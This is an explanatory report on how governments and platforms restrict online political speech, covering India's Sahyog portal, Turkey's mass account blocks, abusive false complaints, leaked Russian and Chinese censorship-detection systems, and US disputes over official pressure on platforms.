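Indian officials can use two legal routes to restrict a post. Section 69A of the Information Technology Act allows blocking on a short list of grounds, such as public order and national security, and requires written reasons and review by a committee. Section 79 protects platforms from liability for what users post, but under subsection (3)(b) a platform loses that protection if it fails to remove unlawful content after an official notifies it (Digital Policy Alert, *Karnataka High Court dismissed X Corp’s writ petition*). The government built the Sahyog portal to send Section 79(3)(b) notices.

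JURIST's *India dispatch* (2025) reports that the Sahyog portal can itself block or remove content automatically. Bar & Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal* more plausibly describes it as a mechanism for routing notices to companies, which would leave the removal to the platform.

By April 2025 India's Sahyog portal connected 65 online companies with officers from every state and union territory and seven central agencies, according to *HC upholds validity of Sahyog portal*, a Drishti IAS summary for civil-service candidates. X told the court that a government memorandum of October 2023 had authorised thousands of officials to send takedown notices. Since a rule change took effect in November 2025, only senior officials can send them, and police officers must rank as deputy inspector general or above.

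Officers below the required rank may still be sending notices. In August 2026 the freelance journalist Sachin Gupta said that police inspectors, who are several ranks too junior, had sent notices to X about two of his posts. One contained a video of a Hindu activist announcing a ritual at an Islamic seminary, and the other showed pilgrims blocking a highway. According to Singh, in *'Bid to eliminate the messenger'*, Gupta said that senior officers in both districts told him they knew nothing about the notices. The police in one district said that the highway video promoted violence. Singh also lists Kejriwal, the youth wing of the opposition Congress party, the newspaper *The Hindu* and a co-founder of the fact-checking site Alt News among those whose posts were affected on Meta's platforms.

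Meta restricted over 41,000 pieces of content in India between July and December 2025, nearly three times as many as a year earlier. X received 29,118 government removal requests in the first half of 2025 and complied with 26,641, or 91%, according to a news story reposted by LexisNexis as *X Corp challenges legality of ‘Sahyog’ portal takedown process before Karnataka HC*. Neither company's figures separate out political speech, and X's include requests made outside Sahyog. X, which has fought the portal harder than any other company, supplied its figures to the court to rebut a judge's finding that it meant to defy Indian law.

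X argues that Section 79 only describes when a platform is immune and gives officials no power to block anything. To block a post, X says, officials must use Section 69A and its safeguards, which the Supreme Court upheld in 2015. The government defended the portal as a tool for coordinating action against unlawful content, according to SFLC.in's *Analysis of X Corp v Union of India Judgement*.

On 24 September 2025 Justice M. Nagaprasanna of the Karnataka High Court ruled for the government and called Sahyog "an instrument of public good". Anand, Bhatnagar and Dubey write in *Due Diligence over Due Process?* that the court treated acting on a notice as part of the due diligence a platform owes in return for its immunity. On this reading a notice is not a blocking order, because the platform may refuse and defend the post if a case comes to court. This is formally correct, but a company with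 three hours to decide, and an employee who could face prosecution, has little reason to risk refusing for the sake of a stranger's post.

X has appealed, but no court is now hearing the argument in full. On 22 July 2026 the Supreme Court stayed four cases about Sahyog in the Karnataka and Bombay High Courts while it considers the government's request that it take them over. In September the Bombay court adjourned its two cases indefinitely, according to Free Press Journal's *Bombay HC Adjourns Kunal Kamra’s Plea Against Sahyog Portal Sine Die*. Notices are still going out. The Gujarat High Court had directed X to join the portal, and in August X asked it to change that direction, according to LiveLaw's *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction* (2026).

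### Turkey's account blocks in autumn 2026

In Turkey, judges can order blocks under Article 8/A of the internet law, which covers national security and public order. During 2025, the communications regulator, BTK, passed these orders to platforms. İFÖD's *Digital Lockdown* (2026) reports that most orders followed a template and gave no specific reasons, and that X quickly withheld the targeted accounts without forwarding the decisions to their owners.

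X at first resisted in public. In March 2025, during protests over İmamoğlu's arrest, it objected to orders against more than 700 accounts, AFP's *Turkey to block over 700 X accounts* (2025) reported. It also went to the Constitutional Court over a demand concerning 126 of them. By autumn 2026 it was carrying out most orders. It made about 90% of the 1,270 accounts named in September's orders inaccessible from Turkey, according to İFÖD figures cited by the journalist Tuğçe Yılmaz in *From newspaper seizures to website shutdowns*. The authorities blocked Yılmaz's own account on 1 October.

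The orders covered another 867 accounts in October and at least 2,810 in November, bringing the three-month total to 4,947. İFÖD's *Üç Ayda On Yılın Toplamı Aşıldı* (2026) notes that this exceeds the roughly 4,800 X accounts blocked under Article 8/A between May 2015 and the end of 2025. But part of the increase comes from a wider definition, because the new count also includes blocks under Article 8, which covers offences such as illegal gambling and obscenity. İFÖD acknowledges that gambling and obscenity investigations account for some of the orders, but attributes much of November's rise to mass blocks on political content.

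The accounts the authorities blocked included those of the news sites T24 and bianet, the Workers' Party of Turkey, a group that protects a lake, and EngelliWeb itself, although the authorities cite public safety. A judge also blocked *BirGün*'s reports on the 19 November hearing of its reporter İsmail Arı, who was acquitted in his disinformation trial.

At least one mass blocking order stemmed directly from the disinformation law. A court had already blocked the account of Hikmet Adal, bianet's freedom of expression editor, on public-order grounds. After he changed his username, another court blocked the account again on 16 October, this time in an investigation into "publicly spreading misleading information", the offence in Article 217/A. The same order covered 98 X accounts and an entire website, according to İFÖD's *Sansür Dalgası Ekim’de de Sürdü* (2026).

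A second case is less clear. On 27 November, ten girls from a children's home and three staff members lost contact for hours during a trip. They were found safe the next day. Istanbul prosecutors then announced an investigation of accounts that had shared untrue claims about the incident. On 30 November, the authorities blocked at least 367 accounts. The timing suggests a connection, but the count doesn't show how many of those accounts had posted about the girls.

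Blocking an account hides years of a reporter's earlier work and everything the reporter writes next, and no judge can have found future reports false. Fırat Fıstık, a reporter who has had an account withheld by X three times, told Yılmaz that courts used to block the address of a single post and now block the whole account. He received no notice of the second and third blocks and needed days to obtain the ruling he wanted to appeal. Courts rejected all of İFÖD's objections on behalf of bianet, EngelliWeb and the association's co-founder Yaman Akdeniz.

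X has not carried out every order. When İFÖD checked, several of the largest accounts named in November's orders were still visible in Turkey, including a food-safety account with 795,000 followers and the account of Nasuh Mahruki, the rescuer jailed in 2024 over his comments on electronic voting. X had withheld the accounts of the journalists Baransel Ağca, Erk Acarer and Ahmet Nesin. X may not have reached the others yet, or it may consider how prominent each account is. Either way, platforms have more room to refuse than a 90% compliance rate implies, which is why 21 organisations urged them in October to resist the orders, according to Associated Press' *Rights groups urge social media platforms to resist Turkish orders* (2026).

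No public evidence shows that a classifier chose these accounts or that X used one to withhold them, and X would need only a list of usernames to do so. In the spring of 2025, the orders even covered accounts with no followers, according to Human Rights Watch's *Social media companies should resist Turkish state censorship* (2025). That looks more like a bulk search than officials reading posts one by one, but a simple keyword search could have found those accounts without a classifier.

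### False complaints

Someone who wants a post removed can also use the platform's complaint system without involving the government. They falsely report the post for something the platform already bans, such as impersonation or copyright infringement, and hope that an automated check or a hurried reviewer accepts the report. This requires no change to the platform's classifier or policy.

In December 2021 Meta announced that it had removed a network in Vietnam that targeted activists and government critics. Its members submitted hundreds and sometimes thousands of complaints against a target. Some set up fake accounts in a target's name and reported the real person as the impostor. In spring 2022 Meta removed about 200 accounts run from Russia that had falsely reported people, mostly in Ukraine and Russia, for hate speech, bullying and running fake accounts. Meta did not say that either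 government had directed the work, and it gave more detail about what the networks attempted than about how often they succeeded.

Meta also says that the number of complaints doesn't decide whether a post breaks its rules. But more complaints can mean more chances for a mistake. If each complaint led to an independent check with a 2% chance of wrongful removal, 50 complaints would raise the chance of at least one wrongful removal to about 64%. A single classifier's errors aren't independent, however, and platforms can prevent this problem by merging complaints about the same post. Attackers can respond by spreading their complaints over many posts and rules. A wrongful removal can also have a lasting effect if it becomes training data for the next version of the model.

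Copyright complaints are especially useful to people who want to hide a news story, since the law gives platforms a strong reason to remove material before checking the claim. One trick is to copy an article to another site, give the copy an earlier date, and accuse the original publisher of theft. Radsch (2023), in *Weaponizing Privacy and Copyright Law for Censorship*, describes officials, businesspeople and the reputation firms they hire using copyright and privacy claims to erase critical coverage from the internet and news archives. She calls such claims "strategic notices against public participation", after the abusive lawsuits known as SLAPPs. Copyright complaints also suit censors because they don't have to mention politics, so an engineer who looked at one would see an ordinary ownership dispute.

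It is uncertain how common this is. For *Cooperative Dynamics of Censorship, Misinformation, and Influence Operations*, Hakami, Feng and Carbunar (2025) surveyed 384 people who had experienced censorship or false information, in countries including Bangladesh, Iran, Venezuela and the United States, and interviewed 30. Participants saw governments, platforms and ordinary users as working together to suppress information. But users rarely learn why a post was removed, so we can't tell from their perceptions how many removals began with a false complaint.

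### Meta's Arabic moderation in May 2021

A classifier can also silence one side of a political conflict without anyone intending it. During the fighting between Israel and Hamas in May 2021, Palestinians and their supporters complained that Facebook and Instagram were deleting their posts and restricting their accounts. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, called for an independent inquiry, and Meta commissioned one from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR).

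BSR reported in September 2022 that Meta had wrongly removed Arabic content at a higher rate per user than Hebrew content. Meta's systems also proactively flagged potentially violating Arabic posts much more often. One reason was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. Another was that it sent some posts in Palestinian Arabic to reviewers who didn't know the dialect. Wrongful removals also led to account penalties that made people's later posts harder to find. Meta left up too much violating content in Hebrew.

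A contractor's employee, working from a US Treasury list that included the Al-Aqsa Martyrs' Brigade, mistakenly added the hashtag #AlAqsa to a block list. Instagram then hid the hashtag from search while the Al-Aqsa mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites, was at the centre of the news.

Someone had changed one entry in a list meant for terrorist groups, and the system had begun to suppress religious and political speech. Outsiders could not have distinguished this from repurposing, because only the record of who added the entry, and from what source, showed that it was a mistake. BSR found no intentional bias at Meta, but it found several cases of unintentional bias and concluded that the company's actions had harmed Palestinians' freedom of expression. Meta paid for the review, but a company that wanted to hide its faults would probably not have published that conclusion, and BSR had access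 to staff and data that outsiders lacked.

The finding is less conclusive about Israel's role. A unit in the Israeli state attorney's office reports posts to platforms for violating the platforms' own rules, without a court order. The Oversight Board asked Meta whether it had received official or unofficial requests from Israel to remove content during the conflict. Meta replied that it had received no valid legal request about the post in the board's case, and declined to provide the rest of the information. The absence of a legal order doesn't rule out government influence, because a referral under Meta's rules would appear in the records as ordinary moderation.

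## What do state-run detection systems look for?

A government that runs its own detection system can find posts without a platform's help, but may still need the platform or the country's internet providers to remove them. Few governments publish how these systems work, so most of the detail comes from a hack in Russia and an unprotected database in China. Both sources show more clearly what the designers wanted than what the software could do.

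### The leak from Russia's internet regulator

The General Radio Frequency Centre (GRFC), a technical arm of Russia's media regulator, Roskomnadzor, monitors the internet, writes reports on banned material and blocks it. In November 2022 the Belarusian hacking group Cyberpartisans said they had copied more than two terabytes of the GRFC's files, which they passed to journalists. *Inside the Censorship Machine*, by the Russian investigative outlet IStories, describes the detection systems documented in the files.

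The hackers openly opposed the Russian government, so they had a motive to make the GRFC look bad. But the GRFC confirmed the break-in, and the files include weak test results and complaints from overworked staff. Someone forging files to make the censor seem able to detect everything would probably have left those out.

The tools the centre used in 2022 were crude. Software searched the news media for keywords and produced a "card" for each suspected violation. An operator read the material and rejected or confirmed the card. Confirmed cards went to the centre's examination department and then to Roskomnadzor. One new employee reported drawing up at least 100 cards a day. On social media, automatic searches covered VKontakte (Russia's largest social network), YouTube and four other services, while staff checked Facebook, Instagram, Telegram and TikTok by hand.

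### The planned system: MIR, Oculus and Vepr

The GRFC wanted to replace these tools with a single system. A crawler, a program that collects web pages automatically, would gather text, pictures, audio and video from social media, news sites and search results. It would send everything to a Unified Analysis Module, where neural networks would pick out banned material and produce forecasts.

MIR was the part for text, and its developers wanted it to pick out the people and organisations named in a post and decide whether the author wrote about them positively, negatively or neutrally. It would also group posts by story, find copies of blocked pages, trace a story to its source, and estimate the age, sex, education and income of its readers. A tone label doesn't measure whether a post is true, so the post about the hospital's oxygen is negative about the health ministry whether or not the hospital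 has any oxygen.

By 2023 MIR was supposed to find calls for the violent overthrow of the government, insults to the president, "fakes" about the president and the state, and "propaganda" about gay relationships. In the summer of 2022 monitoring staff began labelling examples, such as calls for "riots", to train the networks. IStories found no evidence in the leak that the module could yet recognise any of these political categories. It had returned matches only for drugs, suicide, child sexual abuse material and two banned organisations, all in search results from Yandex, Russia's leading search engine.

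The MIR module comes closer to repurposing than the other parts of the system do, because it first worked on material that most governments restrict and staff then prepared to give it political targets. But those targets were already in the plan, and the same agency was already searching for political posts by keyword, so MIR is more accurately described as a censorship system that started with the easier categories.

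Oculus was the part that handled pictures and video. Its specification covered terrorism, drugs and methods of suicide, but also calls for demonstrations, caricatures of the president, comparisons of the president to Hitler or a werewolf, and men wearing make-up. Oculus's main goal, according to internal presentations, was to recognise protests. The clauses on insulting the president and on justifying the overthrow of the government date from 17 February 2022, a week before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

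The specification already included political targets before the GRFC hired a company in August 2022 to do the main development work on Oculus. Targeting cartoonists was therefore part of the plan, not a later use of a finished tool for finding suicide images. It is less clear whether the software could meet the specification. At a demonstration in February 2022, managers said a prototype recognised cuts on wrists, banned symbols and people riding on the outside of trains, but they presented no results for protests. The researchers also admitted that memes would be difficult because they refer to other memes and to recent events.

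Vepr ("boar") was meant to find "points of information tension", meaning publications that could provoke a public reaction, and predict how they would spread and when they would become an "information threat". The centre would then pass the results to the security agencies. A team from the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology studied how to build it. In its technical papers, the team gave perestroika, the Soviet reforms of the 1980s, as an example of what happens when such points grow.

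Vepr would need a description of whom to protect and who counted as a violator, which the GRFC had to agree with the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, and with the agency for technical and export control. The designers also wanted psychological portraits of the people who spread a story, and a stock of fake accounts for getting into closed groups. None of this required anyone to decide whether a story was false. An accurate report about conscripts at the front could cause more "tension" than an invented one, so Vepr was a tool for political control from the start.

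Vepr's forecasts may never have been good. A machine-learning expert who had taken part in the GRFC's expert council told IStories anonymously that a coin toss would be more truthful. The expert thought the wider plan was technically possible but absurdly expensive compared with a few hundred poorly paid moderators, and called it "a great excuse to steal from the budget". That is one person's opinion, but an agency can have reasons to exaggerate its plans for AI.

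### Vaccines, child abuse and the president on one list

The leak includes a list of 101 topics. GRFC staff were already writing reports on many of them, partly by hand, and planned to move most of this work to Vepr. The list therefore describes what the agency monitored or meant to monitor, not a set of labels that a working model could assign.

The heading "Fake news on the internet" covers claims that the coronavirus was man-made, that Russian vaccines were ineffective or harmful, and that people should refuse vaccination. A public health agency in a democracy might track the same claims. The heading "Monitoring of illegal information" covers child pornography and content promoting suicide. It also covers mentions of the investigative outlet Proekt, articles and social media posts by another outlet, The Insider, the Russian service of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, and the whole network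 of Alexei Navalny's supporters. Criticism of the president's activities has its own entry elsewhere on the list, next to insults. Another 13 entries track protests and the public mood, most of them region by region.

Only 18 of the 101 topics appear under headings about false information. Fifteen of those concern the war and are listed under "knowingly false information", the wording of Article 207.3 of the Criminal Code. They include the killing of civilians, Russian losses and mass mobilisation. Russia did announce a partial mobilisation in September 2022 (Domańska and Chawryło, 2025, *The Great Russian Firewall*). A system built on this list would treat the subject of a post as evidence that the post was false.

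Most of the other topics are not even nominally about falsehood. They include criticism of the schools, the police, the state of the environment and the standard of living. The oxygen post would fit under "Criticism of Russian healthcare".

Not every entry was a target for deletion, since the list also covers topics any press office might follow, such as the BRICS group of countries and general mentions of Roskomnadzor. But an agency that monitors a named outlet alongside child abuse material is treating the publisher itself as the violation. The outlet can't avoid this by being accurate, and a simple search for its name is enough to find its work.

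### What the accuracy figures measure

An internal presentation gives January 2022 results for the Unified Analysis Module and the older keyword dictionaries. The figures appear to be the share of automatically flagged items that a person confirmed as violations.

| Type of text | Unified Analysis Module | Keyword dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
| Child pornography | 79% | 34% |
| Narcotics | 72% | 78% |
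| Suicide | 60% | 50% |
| Right Sector (a Ukrainian nationalist group) | 20% | 30% |
| ISIL (Islamic State) | 14% | 27% |
| Hizb ut-Tahrir (an Islamist organisation) | Analysis under way | 43% |

On that reading, the figures measure precision, although the presentation calls them accuracy. To find ten real violations, a reviewer would have to read about 13 items flagged as child pornography, but about 71 flagged for ISIL. The table gives no figures for recall, and the GRFC's own staff decided what counted as a violation.

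The two columns aren't directly comparable, because the neural-network module worked on Yandex search results and the keyword dictionaries on social networks, where banned material may be more or less common. The module's weaker result on extremist groups therefore doesn't show that neural networks were worse than keywords at finding them. The GRFC expected a combination of the two to reach at least 65% by December 2022. That target was probably an average, since the module alone already did better than that on child pornography.

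The results for ISIL and Right Sector are probably weak because a news report, a history lesson and a recruitment notice can all use the same names, though only the last is propaganda. An advertisement for drugs is easier to recognise from its wording. Insults to the president would also be hard to detect, because a reader has to recognise irony and know what the writer is referring to. The table has no row for insults or for false reports about the war, and a precision of 79% on one category does not predict precision on another. These figures therefore do not show that the module could find political speech reliably.

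A censor may not mind low precision. Mistaken flags mostly waste reviewers' time if the reviewers discard them, and an agency that wants to know about all criticism will count fewer flags as mistakes.

### Who receives the reports

GRFC employees wrote reports for the security agencies and the presidential administration so that officials could react quickly to discontent. Much of their material came from Brand Analytics, a private company that sent GRFC daily data on posts that criticised President Vladimir Putin, opposed the war or reported the killing of civilians. The company advertises its system on its website as a way to "listen to the customer". If it used the same software for GRFC, this is the clearest case of repurposing in the leak, although the software's original purpose was marketing, not detecting false claims.

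The centre also ran an encrypted messaging service that connected Roskomnadzor with the prosecutor general, the FSB, the interior ministry, the National Guard and the service that protects the president, according to Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Russia's General Radio Frequency Center Leads Moscow's Internet Crackdown*. So by 2022 a flagged post could reach the people who make arrests. The Cyberpartisans say the regulator sends violations straight to the security services so they can send agents to the region. The leaked files support the existence of the channel, but they don't connect a particular score from the module to a particular arrest.

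### What Russia has put into service since

Oculus went into operation soon after the leak. A GRFC representative told the newspaper *Vedomosti* that the centre had tested it in December 2022, connected it to its other monitoring tools in January 2023 and was using it "at full scale", Novaya Gazeta Europe reported. The representative said it automatically detected extremist themes, calls to illegal mass rallies, suicide, drug promotion and "LGBT propaganda". Experts had earlier said nobody could build such a complex system by December 2022 for the 58 million roubles in the contract. The centre gave no accuracy figures, so it is unclear whether it proved them wrong or launched something simpler than the specification.

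The developers planned for Oculus to analyse more than 200,000 images a day at about three seconds each, or around seven at a time. People had previously checked 106 images and 101 videos a day, probably per operator. This is a large increase but still small next to the Russian internet. VKontakte reports 92.5 million monthly users, so Oculus could check one image a day for roughly every 460 of them. Whoever chooses the images therefore influences what Oculus finds as much as the model does.

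MIR was still in development in 2024, when Roskomnadzor planned to add AI tools for finding reprints and labelling an author's opinion as positive, negative or neutral, according to www1.ru's *Roskomnadzor to Start Using AI to Search for Prohibited Information Online* (2024). The regulator has also tested what large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could do to control "illegal" information. It confirmed the tests to the state news agency TASS, according to the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF).

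Roskomnadzor's head, Andrei Lipov, has said that AI cut the time needed to detect banned content from 48 hours to six, according to www1.ru's *RKN to Force AI to Filter Internet Traffic*. In 2024, the same outlet reported that detection took about three hours in 2023, with a target of one hour by the end of 2026. Unless the six-hour and three-hour figures measure different things, detection had become slower. Both figures come from the agency, and neither measures accuracy.

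Vepr's status is the least certain. The GRFC meant to have it working by the end of 2024, though its staff already expected the war and sanctions to cause delays. Garina (2025), in *Social Media in Russia*, writes that officials say it can find threatening content within minutes. Finding content quickly would not show that Vepr can predict unrest, which was the reason for building it.

The Federal Agency for Youth Affairs also monitors political opinion. Its deputy head, Denis Ashirov, told a parliamentary expert council in October 2026 that it tracks 12.5 million social media accounts every day, according to The Insider's *Russian authorities track 6 million social media profiles critical of the war* (2026). He said that 6 million of them criticised the war or the army, and the agency classes such criticism as "destructive and unlawful information". People couldn't read that many accounts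 a day, so software presumably does the first sorting, but there's no reason to assume that it is MIR or Oculus.

### The new traffic filter

Roskomnadzor has also built a machine-learning system for filtering internet traffic, at a cost of 2.27 billion roubles (about $29 million). The regulator planned the system for 2026 and had completed it by November, according to Meduza's *Russia rolls out AI-powered Internet traffic filtering system* (2026), which cites Forbes Russia. The system runs a Russian-made model on the regulator's own infrastructure.

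The filter does a different job from Oculus, though news reports often mention them together. A 2019 law requires every internet provider in Russia to install filtering boxes that only Roskomnadzor controls. The boxes inspect passing traffic and can slow or block a connection, according to Mediazona's *Behind the curtain* (2026). They recognise a messaging app by the pattern of its traffic. The new model supplements these boxes. Specialists interviewed by Forbes thought the model could spot tools for evading blocks from the size of data packets, how regularly they arrive and how long a session lasts, according to Псковская Лента Новостей's *Роскомнадзор внедрил ИИ для блокировки интернет-трафика, потратив более 2 млрд рублей*.

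Some descriptions credit Roskomnadzor's system with much more. Leonid Konik, a partner at the research firm Comnews Research, said that machine learning would let Roskomnadzor block content by words and sentences instead of addresses. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *The kremlin Is Intensifying Digital Repression* (2026) expected the system to analyse text, images, video and audio, though Ukraine is at war with Russia and has an interest in presenting Russian censorship as total. Encryption also makes such analysis difficult, because most web traffic is encrypted and a box on the network can't normally read the post inside. A model that recognises a VPN (a tool that hides which sites a person visits) can cut off every independent news site at once without being able to tell a true report from a false one.

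The same caution applies to the totals for blocked material. Ukrinform's *Russia planning to introduce AI-powered internet traffic censorship* cites figures from the Center for Countering Disinformation, a Ukrainian state body. The center says that the amount of material Russia blocked in 2025 rose by almost 60% to 1.29 million items, and that material about VPNs and other ways around the blocks grew fastest. The scale is believable, since a deputy head of Roskomnadzor has also cited more than a million blocked resources. But the filtering boxes alone restrict an average of 5,500 new addresses and domains a day, or about two million a year at that rate. These figures evidently count different things. None of them shows how many items MIR or Oculus found, because courts, prosecutors, keyword searches and people reading posts all add to the total.

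### The exposed Chinese dataset

A security researcher known as NetAskari found the Chinese dataset in a database without password protection on a Baidu server. TechCrunch's *Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine* (March 2025) describes 133,000 pieces of content, along with instructions to a large language model. According to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025), the dataset is 300 gigabytes and the instructions cover how to classify and rank content.

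Under its instructions, the model must treat content about sensitive matters in politics, social life or the military as "highest priority" and flag it immediately. The priority subjects include pollution, food safety scandals, financial fraud and labour disputes, all of which have led to protests in China. The model must also flag political satire, including historical analogies about current leaders, and anything to do with Taiwanese politics.

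Judging by the instructions TechCrunch described, the model was meant to flag posts whether or not they were true. The examples include a business owner's complaint about police officers extorting money, a description of poor villages where only children and old people remain, and a news report that the Communist Party had expelled a corrupt local official. The party would presumably consider the last one true. Like Vepr, the model was meant to find subjects that might cause unrest, so it was a censorship or monitoring tool from the start, not a converted disinformation classifier.

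Unlike MIR, this is a policy-conditioned classifier, whose targets are written in ordinary language. It can also look for meaning, which a keyword filter can't. For example, the dataset includes an anecdote about how power fades, built around the idiom "When the tree falls, the monkeys scatter", and such an anecdote need not name any politician.

Much less is known about who made the dataset or how they used it. Baidu rents servers to all kinds of customers, so hosting the dataset doesn't implicate the company. The newest entries date from December 2024, and the instructions don't name the model. The best clue to the owner is a note that the data is for "public opinion work". Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19 told TechCrunch that this phrase usually refers to censorship and propaganda overseen by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Xiao Qiang, who studies Chinese censorship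 at the University of California, Berkeley, called the dataset "clear evidence" that the government or its affiliates want to use language models for repression.

The wording suggests a government customer, but a contractor hoping to win government business would use the same phrase, and China has a large commercial industry that monitors public opinion. TechCrunch opens by claiming that China "has developed" such a system, but a dataset of unknown ownership isn't enough to support that. It is also unclear whether the 133,000 items were training examples, a test set, or posts that a working system was sorting. TechCrunch also suggests that the data could help censor the answers of Chinese chatbots, which must follow the state's content rules.

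If a Chinese agency or platform did use the tool, people probably checked its output. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that AI tools do the first scan and human reviewers make the final decision, particularly in ambiguous cases. Chinese internet users rely on slang and coded references that take deep cultural knowledge to decode. There are no public figures on how often the model in the dataset flagged the right posts.

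### Requests for help with monitoring tools

AI companies sometimes learn about a monitoring system while it is still being planned, because someone asks their chatbot for help. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a user, possibly in China, who asked for project plans and promotional material for a social media "probe". The tool would supposedly scan X, Facebook, Instagram, Reddit, TikTok and YouTube for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content, on behalf of a government client. Like the Russian topic list, this one included both a target that many governments would accept, extremist speech, and one as broad as political content.

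A second user, probably connected to a Chinese government body, asked for help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". It would compare transport bookings with police records to give early warning when certain people travelled, and would not read posts at all. The proposal didn't define who counted as high-risk or Uyghur-related, and a warning score means little without such definitions.

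OpenAI banned both users. It could not confirm that anyone had built either tool, and it attributed the activity to individuals rather than to institutions adopting ChatGPT. OpenAI also chose these cases from among its own users, so the cases don't establish how common such projects are, and an agency using its own models would never appear in the reports.

In an earlier case that included code, OpenAI banned a group of accounts in February 2025, probably from China, whose users had written sales pitches for what they called the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant". According to OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025), the assistant was meant to read posts on platforms such as X, Facebook and Telegram, find calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China, and send the results to the Chinese authorities. The pitches claimed that its findings had already gone to Chinese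 embassies and to intelligence agents watching protests in the United States, Germany and Britain. A sales pitch is weak evidence of what a product has done, and OpenAI could not verify the claims.

OpenAI said that the accounts had broken its rules against "communications surveillance, or unauthorized monitoring of individuals", according to Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025). The monitoring assistant did not appear to run on OpenAI's models. One user had asked ChatGPT to fix its code, in which the model named most often was a small version of Llama, an open-weight model from Meta. Because Llama is a general-purpose model, the developers only had to tell it what to look for, and did not need to convert a disinformation classifier. Closing their ChatGPT accounts would not have stopped them from running a copy of Llama that they had already downloaded.

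## Have anti-disinformation programmes in democracies suppressed lawful political speech?

Officials in the United States, Britain and South Korea have also tried to find and limit false information online, and their critics call this censorship. People arguing about this often treat four different acts as one. If an official reads public posts about the hospital's oxygen and writes a report for the minister, that is *monitoring*. If the official emails the platform to say that a post seems to break its rules, that is a *request*. The request becomes *coercion* if the platform has reason to fear punishment for refusing. If the platform removes the post because it judges that the post breaks its rules, that is the platform's *own decision*.

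In US law, much depends on whether officials asked a company to suppress speech or coerced it. Officials may criticise a company and try to persuade it, but in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) the Supreme Court unanimously reaffirmed that they may not coerce a private company into suppressing speech for them. Courts look at the official's tone and powers, whether the official mentioned consequences, and whether the company took the message as a threat. An email from a regulator can therefore be coercive even if it is polite, and rudeness alone doesn't make an email unlawful. The best evidence is usually the company's internal records, which can show whether it would have removed the post anyway.

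### The detection tools that US agencies funded

In February 2024 the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee published a report titled *The Weaponization of the National Science Foundation*. It accused the foundation (NSF), which funds much of US academic science, of paying for automated tools to censor speech "at scale". NSF awarded nearly $40 million under the programme the report criticised, including $13 million to three universities and a software organisation, according to The Washington Times (2024).

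One of the four projects was WiseDex, for which the University of Michigan received $750,000. It was meant to help platforms find more posts that matched claims their own policies already banned. In its pitch to platforms, the team spoke of taking over the "difficult responsibility of censorship", a phrase critics have quoted ever since. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's Course Correct was a dashboard that showed journalists where false claims were spreading and helped them test corrections. Meedan, a non-profit, worked on tools for fact-checkers, and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied how to teach people to check what they read online.

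Only WiseDex was designed mainly to help companies enforce content rules, and no public evidence shows that a platform used it or any of the other tools to remove a post. An article on the House Judiciary Committee's website said that the tools "could then be passed to social media giants", which describes a possible use. The committee also quoted emails in which researchers said that conservatives and veterans were especially bad at telling fact from fiction online. Those emails are a fair reason to worry about whose posts such researchers would choose as examples of falsehood, but they aren't evidence that a platform removed anyone's posts.

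Senior Democrats on the House science committee called the report part of a campaign to intimidate scientists, according to *Ranking Members Lofgren, Foushee, and Stevens React to Republican Judiciary Committee* (Office of Valerie Foushee, 2024). The researchers defend their tools by saying they left decisions to platforms, journalists and readers. That is true, but it doesn't fully answer the critics, because software that finds every post matching a listed claim works equally well if the claim is true. The grants are evidence that this capability was funded, but not that anyone asked for posts to be removed or that any were removed.

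### What US officials asked platforms to do

The evidence that officials pressed platforms is much stronger. During 2021, White House staff repeatedly asked Facebook why it left up posts that discouraged vaccination, including some that broke none of its rules. In July, President Joe Biden said the platforms were "killing people". Days later, his communications director said the administration was reviewing whether platforms should be legally liable for such posts.

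Internal emails link this kind of pressure to a change in Facebook's rules. In February 2021 the company banned the claim that the coronavirus was man-made, and it lifted the ban in May. In July Nick Clegg, then its head of global affairs, asked colleagues why it had been removing the claim. One replied that the company had been under pressure "from the administration and others" to do more, and shouldn't have done it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote to the House committee in 2024 that officials had pressed the company for months to remove COVID-19 posts, including humour and satire. He called the pressure wrong but said the decisions had been Meta's own.

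This is the best-documented case of official pressure helping to suppress lawful political speech in the United States. The origin of the virus was an open question with political consequences, and for more than three months people could not freely discuss one possible answer on Facebook. But the "others" may have influenced Facebook as much as the White House did, and no published email contains an explicit threat tied to that rule.

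White House staff also asked Twitter in April 2021 why it had not banned Alex Berenson, a former *New York Times* reporter and prominent critic of Covid-19 vaccines, according to internal Twitter messages he later published. Twitter banned him four months later. It restored his account in 2022 to settle a lawsuit and conceded that his posts should not have led to the ban.

The dispute over election posts dates from 2020, during Donald Trump's first administration. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) forwarded local election officials' reports of false voting information to social media platforms. Separately, the Election Integrity Partnership, a research group led by Stanford University and the University of Washington, flagged 4,832 web addresses. The platforms acted on 35% of them, mostly by adding labels, and removed 13%. An FBI agent estimated in testimony that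 platforms took down about half of what the bureau flagged.

These rates are well below those in Turkey and India, where X complies with about 90% of official demands. The companies evidently felt free to refuse many requests, although that doesn't rule out coercion in particular cases.

### Murthy v. Missouri

Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued over these contacts in 2022. In July 2023 Terry Doughty, a federal judge in Louisiana, barred much of the federal government from urging platforms to remove protected speech. An appeals court narrowed the order but agreed that the White House and several agencies had probably violated the First Amendment, by coercing the platforms or encouraging them so strongly that their moderation decisions were no longer their own.

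In June 2024 the Supreme Court reversed that ruling by six votes to three, without deciding whether anyone had been censored. It held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the case. Since they wanted an order about future conduct, they had to show a substantial risk that a platform would soon restrict one of them because of a particular official or agency. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, found no such link in a record of more than 26,000 pages. The platforms had started restricting similar posts before most of their contacts with officials, they had their own reasons to do so, and officials had mostly stopped messaging them about COVID-19 by the time of the lawsuit.

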